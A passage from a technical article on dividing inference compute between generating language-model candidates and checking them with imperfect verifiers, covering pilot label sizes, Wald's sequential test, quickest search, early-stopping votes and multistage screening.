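| Strongest model only | 12.35 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Equal mix of models | 16.73 | 3.62 | 2.33 |
| Most accurate model per unit of cost | 19.81 | 5.31 | 3.74 |

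The 12-point losses on MATH come from small budgets. One sample from the strongest model, Llama-3-70B, takes about eight units, so with a budget of four the "strongest model" rule and the growth rule produce no answer. SPLIT draws three samples from the 8-billion-parameter model and succeeds 36% of the time. Few engineers would follow a rule that gave them no answer, so these losses exaggerate the planner's practical advantage. Iyengar also adapted the growth rule from exponents that Singhi and colleagues fitted to a different problem, dividing compute between one model's solutions and critiques.

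The case for a pilot is stronger when every option fits the compute budget. For agents repairing software, SPLIT set the verifier's strictness separately for each number of attempts. It used no verifier for a single attempt, where filtering cuts success from 32.5% to 25.1%. It used a lenient threshold for two attempts and a stricter one for four or more. This lost 0.33 points on average, compared with 2.62 for a fixed threshold of 0.5 and 3.58 for never using the verifier.

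With language-model judges, SPLIT's best version lost 0.02 points on GPQA and 0.04 on MATH-500. But the reported range of 0.02 to 0.8 points allows a different version of the planner in each setting, and a user has to pick one beforehand. On the software repairs, the version with a single pooled pair of verifier rates lost 2.36 points, only slightly less than the fixed threshold. To choose between the versions, Iyengar fits both to half of each task's pilot candidates and keeps the one that better predicts success on the full set. That automatic choice lost 0.56 points.

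Simpler methods sometimes beat SPLIT. The growth rule did so by 0.04 points on CodeContests with the simulated verifier. With real tests, SPLIT's lead over the strongest model was small enough to be chance, and when Iyengar priced all models equally per token, the strongest model beat SPLIT by half a point. SPLIT's predictions were also not always more accurate than those of a power law fitted to the pilot. With the simulated verifier, SPLIT's predictions for up to 8,192 candidates were off by 1.9 points, against 7.6 for the power law. But the power law was more accurate for coverage (errors of 2.6 points against 3.3) and for choosing the top-scoring software repair (1.6 against 3.3).

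### Why ranking the plans is enough

A planner can forecast badly and still choose well. Let S be a plan's true success on new tasks and e the error in its prediction. The planner chooses a plan because its prediction is at least as high as the prediction for the plan that is really best, so

S(best) + e(best) ≤ S(chosen) + e(chosen).

Rearranging gives a limit on the loss:

S(best) − S(chosen) ≤ e(chosen) − e(best).

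If the predictions for both plans are 10 points too high, the right-hand side is zero and the choice loses nothing. On MATH with the simulated verifier, the largest prediction error among the plans averaged 11.1 points, but SPLIT lost only 0.54 points. Most of the error affected all plans alike, because one random half of the tasks was easier than the other. The evidence for such small losses is experimental, since with 70 tasks in each half, Iyengar's theoretical guarantee only limits the loss to 60 points.

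Some decisions need the absolute figures, such as whether to submit an answer and whether the whole system is worth its cost. With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, submitting is worthwhile only if precision exceeds 50%, and an error shared by every plan can put the estimated precision on the wrong side of that threshold.

Giving different tasks different numbers of candidates also requires ranking the tasks by difficulty. Bae (2026), in *Give Up to Get More*, tested this on stored attempts at mathematics, programming and formal proofs. On the hardest set, with an average of 16 attempts per task, using a related model's past solve rates on the same tasks raised the share solved from 14% to 27%. When Bae added noise to those rates, the gain disappeared once their rank correlation with the true rates fell to between 0.3 and 0.55, depending on the policy. Difficulty estimates based on a task's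 text barely reached that level for the weakest models, so it makes sense to measure the correlation on pilot tasks before relying on such estimates. The gain also nearly vanished when the verifier accepted 5% of wrong candidates.

### How many labels a pilot needs

Suppose a pilot includes 40 wrong candidates and the verifier accepts two of them. The estimate of f is 5%, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 0.6% to 17%. If the true rate were 10%, as in the running example, the verifier would accept two or fewer of the 40 in 22% of such pilots.

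The table shows what that uncertainty means for a budget of 50 units, with p = 5%, t = 90% and independent checks.

| True f | Ceiling with one check | Success, 1 check each | 2 checks | 3 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | 89% | 78% | 74% | 65% |
| 5% | 49% | 48% | 72% | 65% |
| 10% | 32% | 32% | 66% | 64% |
| 17% | 22% | 22% | 54% | 61% |

Forty labels leave the ceiling almost unknown, but they are enough to choose a plan sensibly. Checking each candidate twice is within 7 points of the best of the three plans anywhere in the interval, while checking once can fall 39 points short. With 400 labels and the same pass rate (20 passes), the interval for f would narrow to about 3–8% and the interval for the ceiling to 38–60%.

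Labels on correct candidates matter less here, because a few more or fewer mistakes by the verifier change a small f by a much larger factor than they change t. If the verifier accepted 36 of 40 correct candidates, the interval for t would run from 76% to 97%. With f at 10%, the ceiling would then range only from 29% to 34%.

These intervals assume 40 independent candidates. Wrong candidates for the same task often share a flaw, so the verifier's errors on them are correlated and the formula for effective votes applies. Forty candidates from five tasks, with a correlation of 0.3 within each task, give about as much information as 13 independent ones.

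A poor estimate of f also distorts the estimated base rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a classical correction that recovers the base rate on unlabelled candidates from the share the verifier accepts:

p = (share accepted − f)/(t − f).

In the running example this is (14% − 10%)/80%, or 5%. Using the pilot's estimate of 5% for f would give 11%, more than double the true value. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten labels of each kind, then dividing the rest to make the interval as short as possible. For the running example's rates, the best split under their variance formula is 19 wrong candidates per correct one, the same proportion as in a random sample.

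Whether to add tasks or draw more candidates per task depends on what the pilot has to estimate. For average accuracy, adding tasks usually helps more. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), differences between items account for about 80% of the variance, and repeating every call three times gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as those from a design that used all the available items first. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) puts the best number of runs per programming problem at 0.53 times the square root of the number of generations that the budget for preparing and grading one problem would cover. If it would cover 100 generations, the best number is about five runs. The pilot needs at least two runs per problem in any case, because a single run can't separate differences between problems from random variation.

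Planning for many candidates requires more draws because you have to distinguish hard tasks from impossible ones. With 32 draws instead of eight, a task with a 10% solve rate would have only a 3% chance of producing no correct candidate.

The N with the highest measured accuracy may be highest only by luck. The usual error bars cover each N separately, so Sarkar and Baichoo recommend a band that covers the whole accuracy curve at once. Someone willing to give up two percentage points of accuracy, for example, can safely take the smallest N at which the band's lower limit is within two points of its highest upper limit.

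Their September 2026 paper also shows why such a band requires many answers. In their data, about three-quarters of the variance at 64 candidates comes from differences between questions. If the user will run the same fixed list of questions again, revisiting every question in each round removes this variance. Doing so let them obtain their guarantee for 100 MMLU-Pro questions with only 41% of the answers that a standard design needs.

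Variance between questions affects any plan meant for new tasks. With 100 sampled tasks, their formula adds a margin of 20 points for a 95% guarantee that covers every N up to 64. Reducing the margin to three points would take about 4,000 tasks. SPLIT did well with 64 pilot tasks on MATH because it only had to rank plans, not guarantee their success rates.

A pilot can also run until its estimates are precise enough, so its size need not be fixed in advance. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, August 2026) describes a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that stops testing an item, or a whole group of items, once the interval for its score is narrower than a chosen width. In nine trial evaluations, each with about 200 items and ten runs per item, it would have saved 57–97% of the runs. The average score would have moved by 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1, and by 0.022 at most.

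Those trials used an interval width of five points, which is too wide for a small f. If f could be anywhere from 2.5% to 7.5%, the running example's ceiling could be anywhere from 39% to 65%. Early stopping is also riskiest near zero, where a short run may contain no errors. The tool guards against this by treating the interval as five times wider when the estimate falls below 1%, but an f of 5% wouldn't trigger that. In Pilditch's simulations, nominal 94% intervals contained the true value only about 80% of the time. The method also assumes that items arrive in random order and that items within a group are interchangeable, so a pilot that starts with the easy tasks could stop too soon.

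### What calls for a new measurement

Changing the generator requires new estimates of t and f as well as p, because a stronger model's wrong answers can be harder to catch. Pilot results also become less reliable over time. When Iyengar used the 16 oldest agent systems to forecast how many issues the later ones would collectively resolve, every method's forecast was far too low.

A new kind of task can make thresholds just as unreliable, even with the same model and verifier. *Certified by Abstention* (2026) set thresholds on GSM8K for three ways of scoring Qwen3.5-4B's solutions, aiming for at most 16% errors among accepted solutions, and then applied them to other benchmarks. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several steps of reasoning, 27–34% of accepted solutions were wrong, compared with 33% if every solution were accepted. On a set of school science questions, the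 thresholds were too strict. The model got 93% right, but only 11%, 27% and 60% of its solutions passed under the three scoring methods.

Changing the threshold may not require new labels. If the pilot stored scores instead of verdicts, you can recalculate the error rates at any threshold. But strict thresholds leave very few false acceptances to count. If the true f is 0.5%, a sample of 40 wrong candidates will contain no false acceptances 82% of the time, and zero out of 40 is still compatible with an f of 7%. A new judge model or a reworded prompt is in effect a new verifier and needs a full measurement. If only prices change, rerunning the planner on the old data is enough.

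The share of candidates the verifier accepts can be measured without labels, so it is a useful warning sign between pilots. In the running example it is 14%. A rise to 18% could mean that the generator has improved, with p up from 5% to 10%, or that its wrong answers have become more convincing, with f up from 10% to 14%. Precision would be 50% in the first case and 25% in the second, and new labels are needed to tell which has happened.

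## Checking candidates one at a time and dropping weak ones early

Under a fixed plan, candidates that fail the first check get as many checks as those that pass it, and some of that compute could have been used to generate new candidates. Under a sequential plan, the result of each check determines whether the candidate is accepted, dropped or checked again.

The standard method is the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald devised for quality control in factories and published in 1945. It compares two hypotheses, here that a candidate is correct and that it is wrong, using a likelihood ratio that starts at 1. Each check that accepts the candidate multiplies the ratio by t/f, and each check that rejects it multiplies the ratio by (1 − t)/(1 − f). The test accepts the candidate once the ratio reaches an upper threshold A and drops it once the ratio falls to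 a lower threshold B. Until then, checking continues.

The thresholds determine the error rates. Let α be the chance that the whole test accepts a wrong candidate and β the chance that it drops a correct one. Any run of verdicts that ends in acceptance is at least A times as probable for a correct candidate as for a wrong one. Adding up all such runs gives 1 − β ≥ Aα, and the same argument at the lower threshold gives β ≤ B(1 − α). If the ratio usually lands close to a threshold instead of jumping well past it, both are nearly equalities, so

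A ≈ (1 − β)/α and B ≈ β/(1 − α).

For targets of α = 1% and β = 10%, A would be 90 and B would be 0.101. In the running example, an acceptance multiplies the ratio by 9 and a rejection divides it by 9, so the ratio can only be a power of 9, such as 81 or 729. It has to reach 729 to exceed A and 1/81 to fall below B. The real error rates are therefore lower than planned, at 0.14% and 1.2%, and the test uses more checks than the targets required.

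In 1948 Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that no other test with error rates at least as low as the sequential test's uses fewer checks on average, whether the candidate is correct or wrong. The proof assumes independent verdicts with known error rates, and it covers only the average, so a single candidate can still take many checks. With the running example's verifier, the sequential test needs 3.7 checks on average to judge a candidate with errors of about 0.14% in each direction, while a majority vote of fixed size needs nine.

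### The same budget under four plans

In the running example, acceptances and rejections have equal and opposite effects, so the test only needs a score that rises by 1 for each acceptance and falls by 1 for each rejection. A candidate at +3 has odds of 729 to 19 of being correct, or a 97% chance.

Consider a test that accepts at +3 and drops at −1. Let T be the probability that it accepts a correct candidate and F the probability that it accepts a wrong one. It always stops exactly on a threshold, so Wald's relations hold exactly:

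T = 729F and 1 − T = (1 − F)/9.

Solving them gives F = 8/6,560, or 0.12%, and T = 88.9%.

The average number of checks is the average final score divided by the average change in score per check. A correct candidate gains an average of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 points per check. It finishes at +3 with probability 88.9% and at −1 otherwise, for an average final score of 2.56, so it takes an average of 2.56/0.8 = 3.2 checks. A wrong candidate loses an average of 0.8 points per check and finishes at −0.995 on average, so it takes an average of 1.24 checks. With 5% of candidates correct, the overall average is 1.34 checks, and each candidate uses an average of 1.34 units of compute, including generation.

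A budget of 50 units therefore covers about 37.4 candidates. The test accepts each candidate with probability 4.56%, so the formula for S gives a success rate of 0.975 × (1 − 0.9544^37.4), or 80%.

| Plan | Correct candidates accepted | Wrong candidates accepted | Cost per candidate | Precision | Success with 50 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two checks each, both must accept | 81% | 1% | 1.50 | 81% | 66% |
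| Three checks each, all must accept | 73% | 0.1% | 1.75 | 97% | 64% |
| Three acceptances, stop at first rejection | 73% | 0.1% | 1.30 | 97% | 75% |
| Accept at +3, drop at −1 | 89% | 0.12% | 1.34 | 97% | 80% |

The figures for the last two plans are based on expected compute use. In practice, the number of candidates would vary from run to run, and the budget might run out during a test, but a strict limit of 50 units changes the 80% figure by less than a percentage point.

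Stopping at the first rejection gives the same verdicts as three fixed checks but uses a quarter less compute, which raises success from 64% to 75%. The remaining five points come from keeping candidates that are rejected once after doing well in earlier checks. This helps because a candidate with two acceptances and then a rejection still has a net score of +1, and its odds of being correct are nine times those of a new candidate.

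Raising the upper threshold from +3 to +4 increases precision to 99.7% and adds only 1% to the compute per candidate, because few candidates get far enough to need the extra check. Success rises slightly, to 81%, whereas going from three checks to four with fixed plans at this budget cut success by seven points.

### Finding one good candidate among many

Wald's test was designed to judge a single item. In a search for one good candidate, the searcher can also leave a doubtful candidate and try another. Lai, Poor and colleagues (2011) found the best rule for this kind of search in *Quickest Search Over Multiple Sequences*. They had radios and sensors in mind, such as a wireless device that listens to one frequency band after another until it finds a free one. Their model assumes that there are unlimited sources, each good with the same probability, and that the searcher never returns to an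 abandoned source. The rule minimises the chance of a wrong choice plus a fixed penalty for each observation.

The best rule is to drop a candidate when its probability of being good falls below that of an untested one, and to accept it when that probability passes an upper threshold. In the running example, this means dropping a candidate at −1. All candidates start from the same odds, so the lower threshold does not depend on the base rate p, and only the upper threshold requires an estimate of it.

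The penalty per observation can also be too high for testing to be worthwhile. In some of Lai and colleagues' simulations with very noisy observations, the best policy was to pick a source without testing it, so the error rate equaled the share of bad sources. They also solved the case where the searcher observes two sources at once, in which the evidence needed to accept one depends on how promising the other looks.

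Malloy, Tang and Nowak (2012), in *The Sample Complexity of Search over Multiple Populations*, worked out how many observations such a search needs. Their upper limit for a series of Wald's tests has the form

C/p + log(1/(pδ))/D + a constant,

where δ sets the permitted error, D is the average evidence that one check gives about a good source, and C depends on how hard good and bad sources are to tell apart. The 1/p term is the cost of finding a good source, and the logarithm is the cost of confirming it. They also proved a lower limit for any method that has the same two parts, so no cleverer procedure can avoid the 1/p cost.

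One of their examples is a search for a coin that favours heads among coins that favour tails equally strongly. If good coins land heads 90% of the time and bad ones 10%, each flip is equivalent to one check by the running example's verifier. When the fraction p of good coins is small, the search takes 1.41/p flips, while any reliable method needs at least about 1/p.

The table shows how the checks are split between wrong and correct candidates as the base rate falls. The upper threshold rises by one point with each row, which keeps precision at about 97%. The last column is for a fixed plan that requires the same number of unanimous acceptances.

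| Base rate | Accept at | Checks on wrong candidates | Checks on correct candidates | Total per accepted candidate | Total, fixed plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | +3 | 26 | 3.5 | 29 | 80 |
| 0.5% | +4 | 271 | 4.7 | 276 | 1,183 |
| 0.05% | +5 | 2,719 | 5.9 | 2,725 | 16,381 |

Each tenfold fall in the base rate p multiplies the checks needed to find a correct candidate by about ten, but adds only 1.2 to those needed to confirm it. As the base rate falls, the fixed plan needs 2.7, 4.3 and then 6 times as many checks as the sequential plan. Malloy and colleagues proved that this growing gap is unavoidable, since any plan that gives each candidate a preset number of checks needs on the order of log(1/p) times as many as a sequential one. The gap arises because the fixed plan checks every wrong candidate as many times as it takes to confirm a correct one, while a sequential plan discards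 most wrong candidates after a single check.

### Guessing the base rate and the verifier's behaviour

The upper threshold depends on p, which a small pilot measures poorly. Heydari and Tajer, in *Quickest Search and Learning over Multiple Sequences*, study the search when the base rate is unknown, because the best rules depend strongly on its exact value. Malloy and colleagues recommend guessing low. They show that overestimating p raises the error rate roughly in proportion, while underestimating it lowers the error rate and, unless the guess is exponentially too small, barely changes the number of observations.

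In the running example, someone who believes the base rate is 0.5% when it is really 5% will accept at +4 instead of +3. This raises the compute used per accepted candidate by 3%, from 29.3 to 30.3 units, and precision is 99.7%. Someone who believes the base rate is 5% when it is really 0.5% will accept at +3, and precision drops to 79%.

Wald's test also requires knowing how correct candidates score, which is hard to learn when they are rare. Malloy and colleagues offer a simpler method, sequential thresholding, that for many kinds of score requires knowing only how incorrect candidates score. It takes one observation of a candidate in the first round, two new ones in the second, three in the third and so on. It drops the candidate if any round's total falls below a cutoff, which is set so that half of the remaining incorrect candidates fail each round. A candidate that survives every round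 is accepted. By their formula, the method needs nine rounds to be reliable at a base rate of 5%.

Because each round ignores the earlier ones, the method needs more observations than Wald's test, but only by a constant factor, however rare the good sources are. Astronomers looking for signals from extraterrestrial civilisations use a similar method. They measure a star at a given frequency up to five times and move on after any reading below the threshold. The plan that requires three acceptances and stops at the first rejection works the same way. In the running example, its success rate is five points lower than the full test's.

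Geng, Xu and Lai (2013), in *Quickest Search over Multiple Sequences with Mixed Observations*, aim to shorten the search by observing the sum of two sources at once. The searcher discards both if neither looks good and separates them only if the mixture looks promising. For some distributions, this halves the search time when good sources are rare. The method suits radio signals, which add together naturally. A language model could check in one call whether either of two proofs is sound, but the saving would depend on its error rates for pairs, which someone would have to measure.

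### When a new candidate is expensive

These results on search assume that each observation uses up some of the budget but switching to a new source does not. That is reasonable for a radio changing frequency, but a language model may use far more compute to write a proof than a verifier uses to read it. If replacing a candidate takes a lot of compute, it is worth checking a weak one again before dropping it.

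In the running example, a candidate at −1 has only a 0.6% chance of being correct, compared with 5% for a new one. Dropping at −1 nevertheless throws away 11% of the correct candidates. Dropping at −2 loses only 1.2% of them, at the price of more checks on wrong ones. With acceptance at +3 in both cases, precision is 97% either way, so the two rules can be compared by cost alone. If a check costs c candidates, the average cost per accepted candidate is

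(1 + 1.341c)/0.0456 when dropping at −1, and
(1 + 2.551c)/0.0507 when dropping at −2.

Each numerator is the compute needed to generate and test one candidate, and each denominator is the chance that the test accepts it. The two fractions are equal at c = 0.105. Below that, when generating a candidate takes more compute than about ten checks, dropping at −2 uses less compute. Dropping at −3 uses even less once c is below about 0.01.

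| Cost of one check, in candidates | Drop at −1 | Drop at −2 | Drop at −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.3 | 70.1 | 92.5 |
| 0.25 | 29.3 | 32.3 | 37.8 |
| 0.1 | 24.9 | 24.8 | 26.8 |
| 0.02 | 22.5 | 20.7 | 21.0 |
| 0.005 | 22.1 | 20.0 | 19.9 |

The compute per check has to fall by a factor of more than ten before the best abandonment threshold drops by one step. Near the point where the best threshold changes, choosing the old or the new one makes little difference. At the running example's compute ratio of 0.25, dropping candidates at −2 instead of at the best threshold would raise compute use by 10% and lower the success rate with a 50-unit budget from 80% to 78%. At a ratio of 1, dropping at −2 would raise compute use by 36%.

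A written critique usually takes a substantial fraction of the compute needed to generate a candidate, if not more, so with error rates like these a new candidate should be dropped if it fails its first critique. The reward model that Montgomery and colleagues tested had a checking-to-generation compute ratio of 0.02, which is low enough to make a second check worthwhile. But a reward model gives the same score each time it is run on the same text, so the second check has to be of a different kind.

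There is never a reason to drop a candidate whose score is still zero or above, however much compute generating and checking take. It is at least as likely to be correct as a new candidate, and it has already been generated.

### Stopping a vote early

Most published sequential tests on language-model calls apply to voting, where each call produces an answer and there is no separate verifier. They determine when the leading answer is far enough ahead to stop sampling.

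*CONSOL* (Lee, Qi and colleagues, 2025) applies Wald's test to the two most frequent answers. The two hypotheses are that the answers are equally likely and that the leader accounts for 50.01% of the pair's total. The paper compares this method with a vote over 40 samples.

| Model and benchmark | Accuracy, 40 samples | Accuracy, sequential test | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (low effort), AIME 2024 | 70.0% | 80.0% | 64% |
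| o3-mini (medium), AIME 2024 | 90.0% | 90.0% | 85% |
| o3-mini (high), AIME 2024 | 96.7% | 96.7% | 85% |
| o3-mini (low), GPQA-Diamond | 68.2% | 66.7% | 86% |
| GPT-4o mini, grade-school mathematics | 94.2% | 93.5% | 89% |

The savings are large and accuracy is about the same. The ten-point gain in the first row is three problems out of 30, and accuracy drops slightly on the two larger benchmarks.

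These results provide little evidence about Wald's guarantees, because the test runs with an extreme setting. Telling 50% from 50.01% with low error rates in both directions would take an enormous number of samples, so Lee, Qi and colleagues let the test miss a real leader with probability β close to 1 − α. Wald's formulas then put both thresholds close to 1, so very little evidence ends the test in either direction. They defend this on practical grounds, arguing that when no answer dominates, the leading one is usually wrong, so further samples have little value. The test is then essentially a rule to stop once the leader is a few votes ahead or the vote looks even, and the size of the lead is tuned by hand.

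The procedure also reduces the delay that sequential testing causes. Before each batch, it calculates the smallest number of further samples that could end the vote and requests that many at once, typically two or three. This wastes no samples, because the vote could not have stopped sooner. Checks on a single candidate are harder to batch this way when one rejection can end the test, so a system that needs quick answers would do better to test several candidates in parallel.

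Huang, Ma and Zhou (2026), in *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers*, start from knowledge of how a model's answers are usually spread. On an easy question nearly all samples agree, and on a hard one they scatter. Past questions show how common each pattern is, and the rule stops once the leading answer is the model's most frequent one with a chosen probability 1 − δ. With only two possible answers, one of which appears with probability v, it reduces to stopping at a lead of at least

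log((1 − δ)/δ) / log(v/(1 − v)).

For 95% confidence, that is a lead of two when v is 90% and a lead of eight when v is 60%.

With many possible answers, the exact calculation has to consider every way of matching the observed answers to the expected frequencies, and quickly becomes too slow. Huang and colleagues proved that when the frequencies are known, a rule that counts only the two leading answers and groups the rest together needs no more samples than the exact rule, to leading order, as the required confidence rises. Counting only the leader is worse, because a leader with 40% of the samples is secure if its nearest rival has 10% but not if the rival has 38%.

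In a simulation with eight possible answers and a 95% target, the method used 12.4 samples on average, while an earlier rule that uses no prior knowledge, adaptive self-consistency, used 24.6. Much of the difference arose because the earlier rule exceeded the target by more, finding the most frequent answer 99.5% of the time compared with 96.4% for the method. At settings where both found it 97.8% of the time, the method used 14% fewer samples (14.4 compared with 16.7).

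In the test on real data, the method was applied to a set of common-sense questions after learning answer patterns from other questions in the same set. At a 99% target, it needed 22–32% fewer samples than the earlier rule across three models, and its accuracy ranged from 0.7 points lower to 0.5 points higher. At a 95% target, it stopped after one sample for two of the models because, based on past questions, the first answer would be the most frequent one about 95% of the time.

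All these guarantees concern the model's most frequent answer, which may be wrong. Stopping early saves compute in finding that answer but doesn't raise the highest accuracy that voting can reach. On the common-sense questions, the most frequent answer was correct 87.6% of the time, and the correct answer was among the two most frequent 93.3% of the time.

### A million votes in a row

A lead rule can help much more when a task divides into small steps and the model usually gets each one right. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied one to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves, and one wrong move spoils the solution. An ordinary program solves it easily, but the paper used it to test whether a chain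 of model calls could run that long without an error.

Their system gives each move to a fresh model call that sees only what that move requires. It samples answers until one is k votes ahead of every other, a rule they chose because of the optimality of Wald's test. Suppose the right move appears with probability v and, in the worst case, all the wrong answers agree. The right move then wins with probability

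1 / (1 + ((1 − v)/v)^k).

If v is 99%, a million unassisted moves will certainly contain errors. A lead of three gives a 34% chance that the whole sequence is correct, and a lead of four gives 99%. If v is only 90%, a lead of eight gives 98% and takes about ten samples per move. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, just as the compute needed to confirm a candidate grows with the logarithm of its rarity. Meyerson and colleagues used a fairly small model that does no extended reasoning and completed all the moves without an error.

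The formula requires the right move to be the most likely answer at every step. If a wrong move were more likely at even one step, requiring a larger lead would make failure more certain. Meyerson and colleagues guard against this by discarding any answer in the wrong format, because they think a model that gets the format wrong has probably also made reasoning errors, which other samples may share. Most tasks do not divide into steps this small and clear, and the system was given the steps in advance.

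### Five passes in a row

When answers are whole proofs, the evidence has to come from a verifier. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) describes a system that accepts a proof only if it passes five runs of a language-model verifier. If the verifier reports a fault, the system revises the proof and checks it again, and it drops a proof that keeps showing serious errors. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5, the system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The same models scored between 21% and 38% when they each wrote 32 solutions and picked the best. The two methods used different amounts of compute, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the acceptance rule.

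Huang and Yang did not measure the verifier's error rates. In their experience, it seldom misses a critical error, running it again usually catches one it missed, and it sometimes objects to steps that mathematicians would consider trivial. If it had the running example's error rates and its errors were independent, five straight acceptances would multiply the odds that a proof is correct by 59,049, far more than most searches need, but a correct proof would pass all five runs only 59% of the time.

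Allowing further attempts recovers most of those losses. A correct proof that stays unchanged between attempts takes 6.9 runs on average to get five acceptances in a row. But repeated attempts also make a persuasive wrong proof more likely to pass. A wrong proof that fools the verifier half the time passes a single set of five runs only 3% of the time, but if the runs continued, it would get five acceptances in a row after 62 runs on average. A rule based on consecutive passes therefore needs a limit on attempts, which the system's rule for giving up provides. Wald's test already protects against this because earlier rejections continue to count against the candidate. They should stop counting only when a revision has repaired the fault.

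### Judges with different strengths

The tests so far query one verifier repeatedly. In *Sequential Sampling for Binary Classification* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026), the system can choose at each step among several models that differ in price, speed and error rates. It decides between two possibilities, such as whether a solution is correct or incorrect, and stops when the chance of error falls below a set level.

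They found that the best policy can require every available model, because which model is most useful depends on the evidence gathered so far. When the allowed error is very low, however, two models are enough to come close to the best policy. One should use the least compute to confirm that a correct candidate is correct, and the other the least to confirm that a wrong candidate is wrong. The system runs the first when the candidate currently seems more likely to be correct, and the second when it seems more likely to be wrong.

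Overall accuracy is a poor guide to this choice. In a hypothetical example, two judges use the same compute per call. The strict judge accepts 60% of correct candidates and 2% of wrong ones, while the lenient judge accepts 98% and 40%. Both are 79% accurate on a balanced set. An acceptance by the strict judge multiplies the odds that a candidate is correct by 30, and a rejection by the lenient judge divides them by 30. On average, a call to the strict judge gives about twice as much evidence as a call to the lenient one when the candidate is correct, and about half as much when it is wrong.

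In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the contrast is fivefold, and using only the better model takes three times as much compute as using both. They also compared sequential testing with the best fixed plan. When each verdict carries only a little evidence, the fixed plan takes four times as much compute in the limit of very low error rates, because it must collect enough verdicts on every case to outweigh an unlucky run.

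Their experiment tested how well 18 models judged proposed solutions to 1,084 university-level mathematics questions, one solution per question. At high confidence, the two-model policy usually came within a few percent of a benchmark policy that could use all 18. But the policies ran on simulated verdicts, drawn independently from each model's measured error rates, so the experiment could not show what happens when models misjudge the same solutions. The result is also specific to classification, where a "wrong" verdict needs as much support as a "correct" one. In a search, a wrong candidate only has to be dropped, so the best pair of judges may be different.

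### What repeated mistakes do to the guarantees

These calculations all multiply likelihood ratios as if each verdict were independent evidence. In the modified running example, 5% of wrong candidates pass every check and account for half of all false acceptances. For a test that accepts at +3 and drops at −1, the calculation still gives a 97% chance that an accepted candidate is correct, but the true chance is 48%. The chance of success with 50 units falls from 80% to 47%.

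The sequential test remains slightly better than the fixed plan of two checks, which succeeds 43% of the time under the same conditions. But its errors can't be detected from how quickly it stops, because a persuasive wrong candidate passes three checks in a row and is accepted after the minimum number. Raising the upper threshold doesn't help, because these candidates would pass any number of further checks.

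Repeated mistakes also change the best threshold for dropping a candidate. Dropping at −2 now beats dropping at −1, with a success rate of 49%, even though a check uses a quarter as much compute as generating a candidate. Using more compute to generate candidates mostly adds wrong ones that pass the checks, while keeping correct candidates from being mistakenly rejected raises the share of passing candidates that are correct. The break-even ratio of 0.105 therefore holds only for independent checks.

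Differences in difficulty between tasks do less harm. Suppose again that 10% of candidates are correct on half the tasks and none are correct on the other half. With independent checks and 50 units per task, the test submits a wrong answer on about 5% of the impossible tasks, and the precision of submitted answers is 94% instead of 97%. Errors stay rare in a search of this length because the whole test has a false acceptance rate of only 0.12% per candidate, but a much longer search on an impossible task would eventually accept a wrong answer.

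A planner can account for a verifier's repeated mistakes by using likelihood ratios measured on candidates that passed the earlier checks. In the modified example, these ratios fall from 9 to 1.7 and then to 0.94. A test with a 97% acceptance threshold would then never accept a candidate based on this verifier alone, so the planner would know to look for a different kind of check.

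## Putting cheap checks before expensive ones

Different kinds of checks usually take different amounts of time or compute. A computer can run a few tests on a program in seconds, while an expert may need a day to read a proof. Multistage screening orders checks from least to most resource-intensive and drops some candidates at each stage, so that only the most promising ones reach the final checks. This requires deciding how strict each stage should be, a problem that plant breeders and the psychologists who designed hiring tests worked on decades before language models existed.

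### How strict each stage should be

The statistician William Cochran set out the standard model in 1951, in *Improvement by Means of Selection*. Think of a breeder who wants the crop varieties with the highest true yield but sees only the results of field trials. Suppose that trial results and true yields both follow normal curves and have a correlation of r. If the breeder keeps the best-scoring share α of the varieties, their average true yield exceeds the average of all varieties by

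r × i(α)

standard deviations, where i(α) is how far the average kept variety scored above the mean in the trial, also in standard deviations. For the top 5%, i is 2.06, so a trial with a correlation of 0.8 gains 1.65.

With two stages, let k₁ and k₂ be the cutoffs and φ the height of the normal curve. The gain becomes

[r₁φ(k₁)P₂ + r₂φ(k₂)P₁] / α.

Here P₂ is the chance that a variety exactly on the first cutoff passes the second, P₁ is the chance that a variety exactly on the second cutoff passes the first, and α is the share that passes both.

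The table applies this formula to invented figures. A small trial costs 1 unit per variety, and its result has a correlation of 0.5 with true yield. A large trial costs 10 units per variety, and the two trials' combined results have a correlation of 0.8 with true yield. The breeder wants 50 varieties and has 11,000 units, enough to give 1,000 varieties both trials.

| Kept after the small trial | Varieties at the start | Kept after the large trial | Gain |
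|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 5% | 1.65 |
| 50% | 1,833 | 5.5% | 1.84 |
| 20% | 3,667 | 7% | 2.00 |
| 10% | 5,500 | 9% | 2.07 |
| 5% | 7,333 | 14% | 2.08 |
| 2% | 9,167 | 27% | 2.00 |

Screening raises the gain by about a quarter, because leaving a variety out of the large trial frees enough of the budget to test ten more in the small one. The exact cutoff matters little, since any first cut between 2% and 20% comes within 4% of the best. A plan that is about equally strict at both stages is close to ideal, even though the small trial is much less accurate.

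A strict first cut helps only if the breeder uses the savings to test more varieties. If the breeder had only 1,000 varieties, keeping half of them after the small trial would lower the gain by less than 1%, but keeping 20% would lower it by 6% and keeping 10% by 15%. A language model can usually produce more candidates, so its situation normally favours a strict first cut.

Real breeding programmes run for several seasons and have more stages than this. Robinson (1984) wrote computer programs that compare such schemes by simulation and numerical integration, and applied them to the official testing of cereal varieties in the United Kingdom.

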